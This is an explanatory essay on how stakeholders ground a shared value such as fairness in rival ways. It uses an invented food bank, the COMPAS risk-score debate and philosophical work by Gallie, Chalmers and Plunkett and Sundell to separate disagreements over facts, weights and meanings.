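# Resolving conflicts between stakeholders' rival definitions of the same value

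## What it means to ground a value, and three ways to disagree about one

People in the same institution often use the same word for a value but disagree about what it requires. All the parents at a school want its exams to be fair, but some mean that every pupil gets two hours, and others that slow readers get three. Such a difference can stay harmless for years while people judge each case separately. It becomes pressing when somebody writes the word into a rule or a piece of software, because somebody then has to say which observable facts satisfy it. Several fields study the problem. Social psychologists record what people associate with value words, measurement theorists work on turning abstract concepts into numbers, and computer scientists need definitions of values that a program can check.

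### Why a bare word is not enough

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, use the example of an app for a mutual aid community, whose members offer and request help. The app's records include counts of offers and requests, so the community can define fairness as a condition on those counts: nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. That condition would fail in a second community where volunteers support older people, because the older people ask for help and seldom offer any. This community would define fairness as an even division of the work among the volunteers. Osman and d'Inverno arrange such meanings in a taxonomy, with the abstract word at the top, narrower notions such as reciprocity below it, and properties that a computer can verify at the bottom.

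A longer written principle narrows the choice without removing it. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that a principle can be clear and still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read it and how to weigh it against other principles, so someone has to judge these things. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the latitude annotators have when they use written principles to compare pairs of chatbot answers "alignment discretion". If one answer recommends an aspirin and the other a visit to the doctor, a principle of helpfulness favours the first and a principle of referring people to experts favours the second. Sometimes no principle favours either answer, and the annotator chooses freely. Razeghi points out that cases of these two kinds make up a large part of the data developers use to train models.

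In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's model specification, the company's public account of how its models should behave. Each model then graded replies to various scenarios as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two graders agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles. Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force trade-offs between values, so agreement on everyday requests is presumably higher. However, a single word offers far less guidance than the long, detailed document the graders had.

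### The terms and their notation

The notation below is slightly simplified from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026). A value label, v, is just the word that names the value. A grounding links that label to observable states or actions; many authors call it an operationalization. In numerical form, the grounding is an alignment function, A_v, which gives each option e a higher score, A_v(e), the better it serves the value. For labels v1 to vm, the alignment functions form a list, G_V = (A_v1, …, A_vm).

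How much someone cares about a value is a separate matter. A stakeholder is anyone who holds, applies or is affected by a grounding, and stakeholder j attaches to each value a value weight, w_j, between 0 and 1, with all of j's weights adding up to 1. To compare options, multiply each alignment score by the weight of its value and add up the results:

score for j of option e = w_j1 × A_v1(e) + … + w_jm × A_vm(e)

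The stakeholder's groundings and weights together are the stakeholder's value system.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weighted sum with a driver who can cross a congested city centre or take a slightly slower motorway. The centre route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. Weights of 2 and 1 (equivalent to 2/3 and 1/3) give the centre −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the less efficient motorway because its large advantage in fuel outweighs a small loss of time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that measuring time on another scale can reverse the choice. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until the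 values have been grounded.

### A food bank that has to be fair

A food bank in an invented town plans its weekly parcels with software that is instructed to distribute them fairly. It could follow one of three policies: give every household an equal parcel, size each parcel to the household, or serve the poorest households first and share out what remains. Three stakeholders score each policy's fairness from −1 (thoroughly unfair) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (thoroughly fair).

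| Policy | Volunteers | Council | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parcels | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Parcels by household size | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Priority for the poorest | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

The volunteers, who hand over the parcels, think fairness means giving everyone in the queue the same parcel. The council, which pays the rent, thinks it means having one simple public rule that any resident can check. A rule based on household size meets that test nearly as well as equal parcels do, but an inquiry into people's finances does not. The charity, which works with families in debt, thinks fairness means food going where the need is greatest.

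### Disagreeing about facts, weights or groundings

Two workers at the charity might both hold that fairness means serving the greatest need. One thinks large families are the poorest people in town, and so supports allocating parcels by household size. The other thinks pensioners living alone are the poorest. They disagree about a fact, and income records would largely settle the disagreement.

A disagreement about weights needs a second value. Suppose it is thrift, meaning that little food is thrown away, and everyone agrees that parcels by household size score 0.4 for thrift and the other two policies score 0. Two council officers accept the council's fairness scores. One gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and thrift 0.1, which yields 0.54 for equal parcels and 0.49 for parcels by household size. The other weights the two values equally and gets 0.30 and 0.45. They recommend different policies,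 though they agree on all the facts and on what both words mean.

The volunteers and the charity disagree about how to ground fairness. Even if they had the same income records and cared only about fairness, they would still support opposing policies. More data will not help, and neither will urging them to take fairness more seriously, since each side would then press harder for its own policy.

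Some disagreements are about how to measure a value, and fall between disputes over facts and disputes over meaning. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues on evaluating AI systems, divides measurement into two steps. People first narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition that names observable phenomena, and then build an instrument to measure those phenomena. The charity's workers might agree that need means having too little money left for food after rent, but disagree about whether a form or an interview measures that better. Wallach and colleagues would call this an operational debate, and the dispute between the charity and the volunteers a conceptual one. They separate the two partly for democratic reasons, since a volunteer can argue about a written definition but will struggle to find the same choice inside a scoring program.

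### How a dispute over a grounding passes for something else

The best-known dispute about meaning that looked like one about evidence concerns COMPAS, software that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) retrace it in *Measurement and Fairness*. An investigation by Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly gave high-risk scores more often to Black defendants and wrongly gave low-risk scores more often to white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the software, replied that a high-risk score went with the same probability of reoffending for both groups. The critics' test requires similar error rates for both groups, while the company's requires that a given score mean the same for both. Several later papers proved that a system of this kind cannot pass both tests when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and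 Wallach conclude that the parties were defending different understandings of fairness, and that the mathematics hid the choice between them from the people with most at stake.

The COMPAS dispute was also about measurement. COMPAS counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. Someone could accept either side's idea of fairness and still object to this measure, so a single controversy can involve more than one kind of disagreement, and settling one doesn't settle the others.

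A dispute over how to ground a value can also look like a difference in how much people care about it. For years moral psychologists used a questionnaire that treated fairness as one concern, and American liberals scored slightly higher on fairness than conservatives, which suggested that they cared slightly more about it. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the questionnaire and split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward in line with merit and contribution). In a study of 3,902 people from 19 populations, liberals tended to value equality and conservatives proportionality, a difference that the single fairness score had hidden. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, a study plan that does not yet have results, see the same tension in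 German arguments over welfare reform and inheritance law.

These findings can also be described as a disagreement about how much weight to give two values, with left and right agreeing on what each one means. Atari and colleagues treat equality and proportionality as separate moral concerns, and stress that they are not two ends of one scale, since a person can hold both. Whether a conflict counts as one of weights or of groundings thus depends partly on how many labels one starts with. This changes little for the food bank, because its instruction contains only the word "fair", and whoever programs the software must still decide how much fairness depends on equality and how much on need.

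Surveys that ask how important a value is to people can miss conflicts over what it means. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as highly as people in other European countries did, yet endorsed gender equality less. The two attitudes were slightly negatively correlated in Turkey but positively correlated in most of the other countries.

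In their own experiments, however, they asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which a given value mattered, and found several differences between the countries in the behaviour people named. In a second study, with 677 participants, people could match behaviours to the right values even when only participants from another country had come up with them. So if stakeholders give different examples of fairness, that is weak evidence of a conflict. One also has to ask each of them about the others' examples, as in the food-bank table.

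The food bank example shows how large the error can be. A volunteer who weights fairness and thrift equally scores equal parcels at 0.30 and parcels by household size at 0.15 (half of −0.1 plus half of 0.4), and so chooses equal parcels. The council officer, with the same even weights, chose parcels by household size. An onlooker who assumes that both mean the same thing by fairness, and uses the council's scores for both, can explain the volunteer's choice only by a fairness weight above 0.8, when the true weight is 0.5. The onlooker would conclude that the volunteer cares far more about fairness than about thrift, but the volunteer and the officer differ only in one cell of the table.

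This matters for methods that infer people's values from their choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a near-consensus on what each value means and let only the weights vary between groups. They give medicine as an example of a field where this assumption is reasonable. In their paper on the value systems of individual agents, they concede that it need not hold in general and give fairness as the exception.

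### Measuring how far groundings differ

The same line of research offers two measures that help to test the assumption. The discordance between two groundings is the share of pairs of options that they rank differently:

discordance = pairs in a different order ÷ all pairs compared

Three policies make three pairs. The volunteers rank equal parcels first, parcels by household size second, and priority for the poorest third. The charity reverses all three pairs, so its discordance with the volunteers is 3/3 = 1, the maximum. The council ranks the policies in the same order as the volunteers, so their discordance is 0.

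The coherence of a proposed shared grounding is one minus its average discordance with the individual groundings. Suppose someone proposes ranking equal parcels above household size, and household size above poorest first. The proposal's discordance is 0 with the volunteers, 0 with the council and 1 with the charity, so the average is 1/3 and the coherence is 0.67. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) computes coherence from whatever pairwise comparisons each person has made, so nobody has to score every option.

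No other order of the three policies scores above 0.67, because two of the three stakeholders agree on every pair. Moving household size to the top as a compromise lowers the coherence to 0.56. The average also doesn't show how the disagreement is distributed. It would still be 0.67 if each stakeholder objected to one pair in the shared order, which is a much milder conflict than the charity objecting to all three pairs.

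Discordance also misses differences in scores that leave the ranking unchanged. The volunteers and the council have a discordance of 0, yet the volunteers give parcels by household size a score of −0.1 and the council gives them 0.5. That gap led the volunteer and the officer with identical weights to different policies. It would also matter if the food bank ruled out policies that score below zero, because parcels by household size would then be acceptable under the council's scores but not under the volunteers'.

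Comparing the scores directly shows the size of the gap. The average difference is 0.2 between volunteers and council, and about 1.07 between volunteers and charity. Unlike a comparison of rankings, this assumes that a 0.5 from the council expresses the same degree of fairness as a 0.5 from the volunteers. A group that has to choose one policy on fairness alone may need only the ranking, but the scores matter once other values enter the decision.

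### Ways of settling the conflict

The food bank's stakeholders should first make sure that they disagree, and are not just using one word for two different things. If the conflict is real, they have several ways to deal with it:

- They can let the meaning vary with the setting, with equal parcels at the weekly counter, say, and need as the test in a winter emergency.
- They can merge their scores by formula. Lera Leri and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating Value Systems for Decision Support*, describe a range of formulas, from one that seeks the greatest total benefit to one that seeks the most equal treatment of the parties.
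- Each group can keep its own grounding, which would mean separate distribution points under separate rules.
- They can argue, in the hope that reasons change somebody's mind.
- They can bargain, either over a shared meaning or over a rule that all of them accept while they go on meaning different things by "fair".
- They can leave the choice to whoever designs the software.
- They can ask the people affected, in this case the households that eat the food, who have no column in the table.

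## When two groundings are a real disagreement and not two uses of a word

The volunteers and the charity rank the food bank's three policies in opposite orders, but they may simply mean different things by "fair". An American and an English visitor might likewise argue over whether players may carry the ball in football, until one of them realises that they have two games in mind. Introducing a second word would resolve the dispute over "fair" if it is of this kind, but not if the stakeholders really disagree.

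### One concept, several conceptions

Philosophers often describe disputes that survive such a clarification by distinguishing a concept from conceptions of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls observed that people with opposed views of justice can still agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons when assigning basic rights and duties, and that their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. This shared idea is the concept of justice, and a conception of justice is an account of which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

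Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, applied the distinction to instructions, a case similar to the food bank's software. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but a child could persuade him that the instruction covers a case he had never thought of, or even that one of his examples was mistaken. He has given the children the concept of fairness and left them to find the best conception of it. If he had meant "avoid whatever I now consider unfair", he would have given them his own conception, and they would have had to study his opinions.

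The food bank's stakeholders seem to share a concept in this sense. All three would accept that no household should get more food than another without a good reason, and would object if a volunteer put the best tins aside for a cousin. They disagree about what counts as a good reason. The volunteers recognise hardly any, the council recognises those that a resident can check, and the charity recognises need. A grounding is more specific than a conception because it names the observable facts that count, so one conception can have several groundings.

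### What makes a concept essentially contested

Some concepts seem to attract rival conceptions without end. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, illustrates them with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Nobody keeps score, and supporters hail whichever team they think bowls best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each has followers who call it the true champion. Gallie lists five conditions that define an essentially contested concept:

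1. People use the word to credit somebody with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts in different orders of importance without absurdity.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, understands something of their criteria, and uses the word against them.

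Gallie admits that a merely confused word could meet all five conditions, since the supporters might be watching different games without knowing it. He therefore adds two more. All sides must trace their use of the word back to an exemplar, a past performance or tradition whose authority they accept. It must also be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves on what the exemplar achieved.

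"Fair" at the food bank easily meets the first five, but the sixth takes more thought. Suppose all three stakeholders admire Britain's wartime food rationing. The volunteers could point to the basic ration everybody received, the council to the published rules, and the charity to the extra milk for expectant mothers and small children. Each could then claim to carry on the same tradition. Without a common model like this, Gallie would have less reason to say they were contesting a single concept.

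The seventh condition is the most doubtful. Gallie warns that rivalry can frustrate the activity the concept exists to encourage, or do more harm than good. He wonders whether competition over the word "democracy" has mainly fed conflict between nations. Similarly, a dispute over fairness that closed the food bank would be unlikely to improve anyone's idea of fairness.

### Does it follow that no grounding is neutral?

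Gallie's conditions suggest an argument with direct consequences for anyone who programs a value into software:

1. A contested value has several parts, which people can rank in different orders.
2. A grounding that chooses between options has to rank the parts.
3. Nothing that all sides accept fixes the ranking.
4. A grounding is neutral only if it relies on nothing that one of the sides rejects.
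5. So no grounding that chooses between the options is neutral.

The first premise fails if the parts are separate values that share a label. Gallie's example of social justice comes close to this. He finds two popular descriptions of it, one that people should get what they merit and the other that everyone who cooperates should get the necessities of a worthwhile life. One could give each description its own label, as Atari and colleagues did with equality and proportionality, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight each gets.

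The second premise holds only where the parts favor different policies. If one policy were better than the others on every part, no one would have to rank the parts. The food bank has no such policy, because the charity ranks every pair of policies in the opposite order from the volunteers. But all three conceptions rule out serving the volunteers' friends first. A grounding that only rules out such policies is neutral between the three stakeholders and worth having, although it doesn't settle which of the remaining policies to adopt.

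The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Gallie sees no prospect of a general principle for deciding which team has played best. He contrasts this with science, where rival hypotheses compete under accepted methods and most eventually lose. But people would also disagree for centuries if the question had an answer that was very hard to find. Dworkin believed that some conceptions of a contested concept are better than others and that judges have a duty to look for the best. Even if he was right and need is the best reason for giving a household more food, the volunteers would still reject it. The argument therefore needs only the weaker claim that the sides do not currently share a premise that settles the ranking, which one can check by asking them.

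The fourth premise sets a high standard for neutrality. If a grounding only had to be tolerable to every side, one that favoured parcels by household size would come close to qualifying, since nobody scores that policy below −0.1. But the volunteers would have made a concession to reach it, and they could fairly object to calling it neutral.

Gallie argues that some changes of allegiance between rival versions of a contested concept are more rational than others. He therefore disagrees with people who infer that every version is as good as any other. He pictures a wavering supporter who watches a rival team bowl, sees how well it carries on the exemplar's way of playing, and is won over. Firmer supporters keep their allegiance but recognize that their own team now has a challenge to answer. An argument for one version of a concept can likewise have a force that people acknowledge even when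 it doesn't convert them.

The charity could try this kind of argument on the volunteers by asking why "the same for everyone" means the same for every household and not for every person. An equal parcel gives each member of a family of six a sixth of what a pensioner living alone receives. The argument starts from the volunteers' own conception, and it might move them towards parcels based on household size without appealing to a neutral principle.

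Whoever chooses a complete grounding for a contested value takes a side, but some sides have better arguments than others. Gallie hoped that people who understood this would argue better, because they would treat rival uses of a concept as a continuing source of criticism of their own use. He also saw that some people might turn to force once they lost hope of winning by argument.

### Banning the word

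All of this assumes that the stakeholders are disagreeing about the same thing. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers (2011) calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what a word means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man has gone round the squirrel. He has if "go round" means to pass to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means to get behind it at some point. Once people separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

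People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't depend on definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then try to state, in the words that remain, a disagreement that they still have and that was part of the original dispute. A rough check for whether it was part of that dispute is whether agreement on the new sentence, either way, would bring reasonable people to agree on the old one. The dispute was not wholly verbal if the parties find such a sentence, and probably was wholly verbal if they don't.

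Where the parties have offered rival definitions, Chalmers replaces the word with numbered terms. For the food bank these might be:

- **fair-1:** everyone in the queue gets the same parcel;
- **fair-2:** one simple public rule, which any resident can check, settles who gets what;
- **fair-3:** food goes where the need is greatest.

All three stakeholders can agree that equal parcels are fair-1 and fair-2 but not fair-3, and that priority for the poorest is only fair-3. They still disagree about what the food bank should do with this week's food. The charity says the poorest households should be served first, and the volunteers say nobody should go home with less than the next person in the queue. The dispute is real because the food bank can't act on both answers, and neither answer contains the word "fair".

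The dispute would be merely verbal if a volunteer instead said that of course the poorest should get more, but that this is kindness and not fairness. This volunteer and the charity would want the same food to go to the same people, and differ only over what to call it. The word would still matter, because the software's instruction contains it. Chalmers allows that a dispute about a word can have serious consequences when a law, a contract or a public attitude depends on the word, as with "murder", "marriage" and "torture". Here, someone can easily fix the problem by deleting "fair" from the instruction and writing down what both of them want.

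The test can also expose false agreement. Chalmers notes that people sometimes accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. The stakeholders could have agreed for years that "the food bank must be fair" because they meant different things by "fair."

The method has one known gap, which is that someone might suspect "should" also means different things to the volunteers and the charity, and ban it too. After a few more rounds, the parties would have no moral words left and would stop arguing, but that wouldn't mean they agreed. Chalmers thinks a few words, probably including "ought", express concepts so basic that no one can restate a dispute about them in simpler terms. He calls such disputes bedrock, and thinks people can seldom plausibly claim to have reached it. In a practical case, another check is whether the parties would still choose different policies.

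The numbered terms have a counterpart in formal logic. In *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, Halpern and Kets (2018) let each agent interpret the same sentence in its own way. They were responding to the game theorist Robert Aumann, who proved that people who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they have ended up with different ones. Such common knowledge is possible when the sentence is ambiguous, so the volunteers and the charity could start from the same assumptions, read the same records and openly give different probabilities to "last week's parcels were fair", and neither would have a reason to change its estimate. Halpern and Kets also show that models without ambiguity can represent the same situations, provided the language has sentences about how each agent interprets the others, so in effect the stakeholders lose nothing by spelling out what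 they each mean by "fair".

### Disagreeing about how to use the word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that two people can really disagree even if they mean different things by their words, though many philosophers have reasoned that such people would be talking past each other. Say two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about the taste, and no settled fact determines how hot a dish must be to count as spicy, so each cook is arguing for a threshold. The threshold matters to them because cooks stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy.

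Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers push for a view of how people should use a word by using it, without explicitly discussing it. The same can happen with words that have no sliding threshold. Callers to a sports radio programme argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes, though they all knew which races he had won. Similarly, one speaker might say that waterboarding is torture and another that it isn't. The first follows the United Nations, which defined torture by severe suffering. The second follows a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting damage to a major bodily function.

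Both speakers may be saying something literally true, each in their own sense of the word. But each also conveys that moral and legal debate should use the word their way, and they disagree about that. Plunkett and Sundell hold that people disagree when they accept things, such as beliefs or plans, that place rationally incompatible demands on them. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), they distinguish negotiations over how a word should be used from descriptive disputes about how people already use it. A survey of the town could establish what most residents mean by "fair", and the charity could accept the result but still want the software to use the word differently.

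The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that people don't think they are arguing about words. Someone who says that waterboarding is torture wants to talk about torture. Plunkett and Sundell reply, in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, that speakers can disagree about several things at once and often care more, with good reason, about things other than the word. That seems right for the food bank, where the charity cares about hungry families and argues about "fair" because the software acts on the word's definition.

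Other critics think the account makes it too easy for speakers to be right. If people's habits of use settled what they meant, a lawyer who defined torture as giving sweets to prisoners would be right every time he applied the word. But real lawyers defend their definitions by citing statutes and precedents, and they may change their minds when they learn what waterboarding does to people. They regard such a change as a correction, not a change of topic. These critics find it simpler to suppose that both sides mean the same thing and that at least one of them is mistaken about it. Plunkett and Sundell's position allows for this. They treat habits of use as important evidence about meaning that other evidence can outweigh, and claim only that disagreement by itself doesn't prove a shared meaning.

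On Plunkett and Sundell's account, the speakers disagree over which meaning should fill a certain role, such as marking out what interrogators may not do. A further objection is that people who differ over "torture" will probably differ over the role too, and then they again seem to have no real disagreement. This is a serious problem for a general theory of moral argument, but less serious for a food bank. There, one field in one program decides who gets which parcel, so two plans for the same tins can't both go ahead, whatever the planners mean by their words.

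On both theories, therefore, the dispute between the volunteers and the charity is real, but the way to settle it differs. If the two sides mean the same thing by "fair", one of them may be wrong, and argument might show which. If they are negotiating what the word should mean, they have to ask which use would serve this program best, and the answer might be different for another program.

### COMPAS: two exact meanings that cannot both hold

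Each side in the COMPAS dispute defined fairness precisely enough to calculate it. Angwin and colleagues, writing for the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants not rearrested within two years, 44.9% of Black people had received such a score, compared with 23.5% of white people. The critics wanted equal error rates, and Northpointe wanted a high score to be right equally often for both groups (equal predictive value).

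Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed how the two are connected. Four quantities describe how the software performs for a group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software fails to flag.
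- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

They always satisfy this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting the people flagged. The software correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the whole group that it flags wrongly, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives the share of non-reoffenders that it flags wrongly.

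Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the software has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, as the company's test requires, but people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. The designers could equalize the false positive rates by flagging more people in group B until its rate also reached 40%. If the software still missed 40% of reoffenders in group B, it would then wrongly flag 280 people there, and its flags for that group would be right 39% of the time. The designers could instead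 lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 17% while keeping flags right 60% of the time. The software would then miss 74% of the reoffenders in group A, compared with 40% in group B.

The critics' and the company's tests therefore can't both hold when base rates differ and the software flags some people correctly and others wrongly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for graded scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Neither proof gives a reason to prefer one test to the other, or sets a minimum size for the gap between the groups' results. If the software in the example had a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the two false positive rates would be 0.05 and 0.02. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell and colleagues found many models with only small gaps between groups on all three measures,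 even when the base rates differ moderately.

Chalmers's test confirms that the disagreement is about more than the word "fair". Without using that word, both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether a court should rely on software that flags harmless people in one group more than twice as often as in the other.

Philosophers and lawyers have since argued about which test to prefer. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman says she thinks equal predictive value is poorly suited to measuring fairness, because it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what people do to one another. She gives more weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it reflects how the designers balanced the harm of detaining a harmless person against the harm of releasing a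 dangerous one. She argues that a difference in that balance between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness but doesn't prove it.

Brian Hedden reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Someone uses only the labels to predict whose coins will land heads. Suppose, for illustration, that half the coins in the first room have a 0.9 chance of heads and half have a 0.1 chance, while in the second room half have a 0.6 chance and half have a 0.4 chance. Predicting heads for every coin above 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 0.10 in the first room and 0.40 in the second. Hedden thinks nobody in either room has a complaint, since the predictor used the best possible information and ignored which room each person was in. He concludes that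 equal error rates can't be a requirement of fairness.

The same example counts against requiring equal predictive value at a single cut-off, because the predictive value is 0.9 in one room and 0.6 in the other. Calibration within groups is the only standard statistical test that Hedden's argument doesn't rule out. It requires that among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% in each group turn out to be positive cases. This gives only limited support to Northpointe, which defended its scores in much these terms, because software that gave every defendant the average rate for their group would also be calibrated, and few people would call it fair. The rooms also aren't much like racial groups, because they involve no history of mistreatment. Hellman's argument seems the better guide where a flag leads directly to a penalty, and Hedden's where people want an honest estimate and will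 decide separately what to do with it. Amsterdam's officials faced a similar choice of test when they built a model to select welfare applications for investigation.

### Rejecting groundings that measure nobody's conception

Some groundings deserve rejection whichever conception is right. In social science, a construct is an abstract idea that researchers want to measure, and a measure has construct validity if it captures that idea. Jacobs and Wallach, who brought this standard into the debate over fair algorithms, break it into several checks, including whether the measure covers the whole idea and nothing else, whether it agrees with other measures of the same idea, and whether it is tracking something different.

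Suppose the food bank's programmer decides that the fairest policy is the one that draws the fewest complaints. This standard measures willingness to complain, which none of the stakeholders meant by "fair", and it fails on all three of their conceptions. People may complain about parcels that are exactly equal. If any resident can check a rule, any resident can also find fault with it. The poorest households may keep quiet for fear of losing their food.

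Other groundings don't fit the conception they are supposed to measure. If need means having too little money left for food after rent, a score based on income before rent will underestimate the need of a household with decent wages and very high rent. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes an error of this kind in American health care. Software chose patients with serious health needs for extra help, and estimated those needs by predicting how much each patient's care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developers had measured spending when they wanted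 to measure need, a mistake people could recognize without choosing between theories of fairness.

COMPAS has a similar weakness, because the base rates in its evaluation count arrests, not crimes. Suppose 60% of each group in the table reoffended, but the police caught five in six of the reoffenders in group A and only half of those in group B. The records would show base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, as in the table, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. People arguing over which fairness test to apply to these records would miss the larger problem that the records mismeasure reoffending, which gives both sides reason to reject them.

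Equal error rates and equal predictive value both pass these checks, since each captures what its defenders mean by fairness. So do the volunteers' identical parcels and the charity's priority by need. One of Jacobs and Wallach's checks, consequential validity, also covers what happens to people once an institution starts to use the measure. A court that adopted COMPAS scores might detain more people from heavily policed districts, which would change the lives that later scores describe. But whether that counts against the measure depends on how much harm to defendants someone will accept for public safety, and the two sides may disagree about that too.

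## Letting the meaning vary with the context

Two groundings can pass every check of this kind and still look like rivals because nobody has said where each applies. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, give the example of gender equality. At work it means equal recognition for equal work, in pay and promotion. At home, an even division of chores reflects it better. An employer and a married couple would therefore list completely different requirements for gender equality, but neither would have a reason to object to the other's list. Montes and colleagues conclude that a value stays the same across situations while the goals that express it change.

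A context-indexed grounding is one that holds only in a named setting. The alignment function A_v(e) becomes A_v(c, e), so an option's score depends on the context c as well as the option e. Two stakeholders then conflict only if they score the same option differently in the same context. They have no conflict if each, when asked, agrees that the other's grounding is right in the other's setting.

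### How a value taxonomy records contexts

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, turn their taxonomies of values into a structure that a program can use. A taxonomy V = (N, E, I) has three components:

- **N** is the set of nodes, which are either labels or checkable properties.
- **E** is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones. A node can have several parents ("equal treatment" falls under both "social justice" and "equality"), but no chain of arrows leads back to its start.
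- **I** gives nodes an importance, which in the examples runs from −1 (opposed) through 0 (irrelevant) to 1. A parent's importance is the average of its children's.

Every context c has the same nodes and arrows but its own importance function, I_c. Setting a property's importance to zero switches it off in that context. If a community needs a property that the graph lacks, somebody first adds it to the general taxonomy, where other communities can also find it.

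These importance numbers compare properties that might all count as fairness, so switching a property on or off changes the grounding. They differ from value weights, which compare one value with another, such as fairness with thrift.

### Two communities and one app

The mutual aid app in Osman and d'Inverno's example is a real app called uHelp, which people use to find help among their acquaintances, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. Fairness came up in design meetings with potential users. The first community, single parents from a Barcelona association (single mothers, in the shorter of the two papers), wanted balanced give and take. The developers later discussed the app with the volunteers for older people, who wanted an even workload.

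Osman and d'Inverno ground these two ideas in three properties:

- **p1:** a member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help.
- **p2:** a member's requests are in proportion to the number of times others chose them to help.
- **p3:** the volunteers' tasks are spread evenly, to within a set margin.

They imagine that p2 came first and blocked requests from members who often volunteered but whom nobody picked, so the community added p1. (The formulas they print for p1 and p2 have the inequality the wrong way round.) Each community then sets its own importance for the three properties:

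| Property | Volunteers for older people | Single mothers, after revision |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| p2 | 0 | 0 |
| p3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The mothers began with balanced give and take alone. Osman and d'Inverno then ask the reader to assume that the mothers saw the other community's version, decided that an even workload mattered to them too, and revised their own. The revision is appealing because one group learns from another's grounding without giving up its own. Since it is hypothetical, it illustrates what the taxonomy allows and isn't evidence that communities behave this way.

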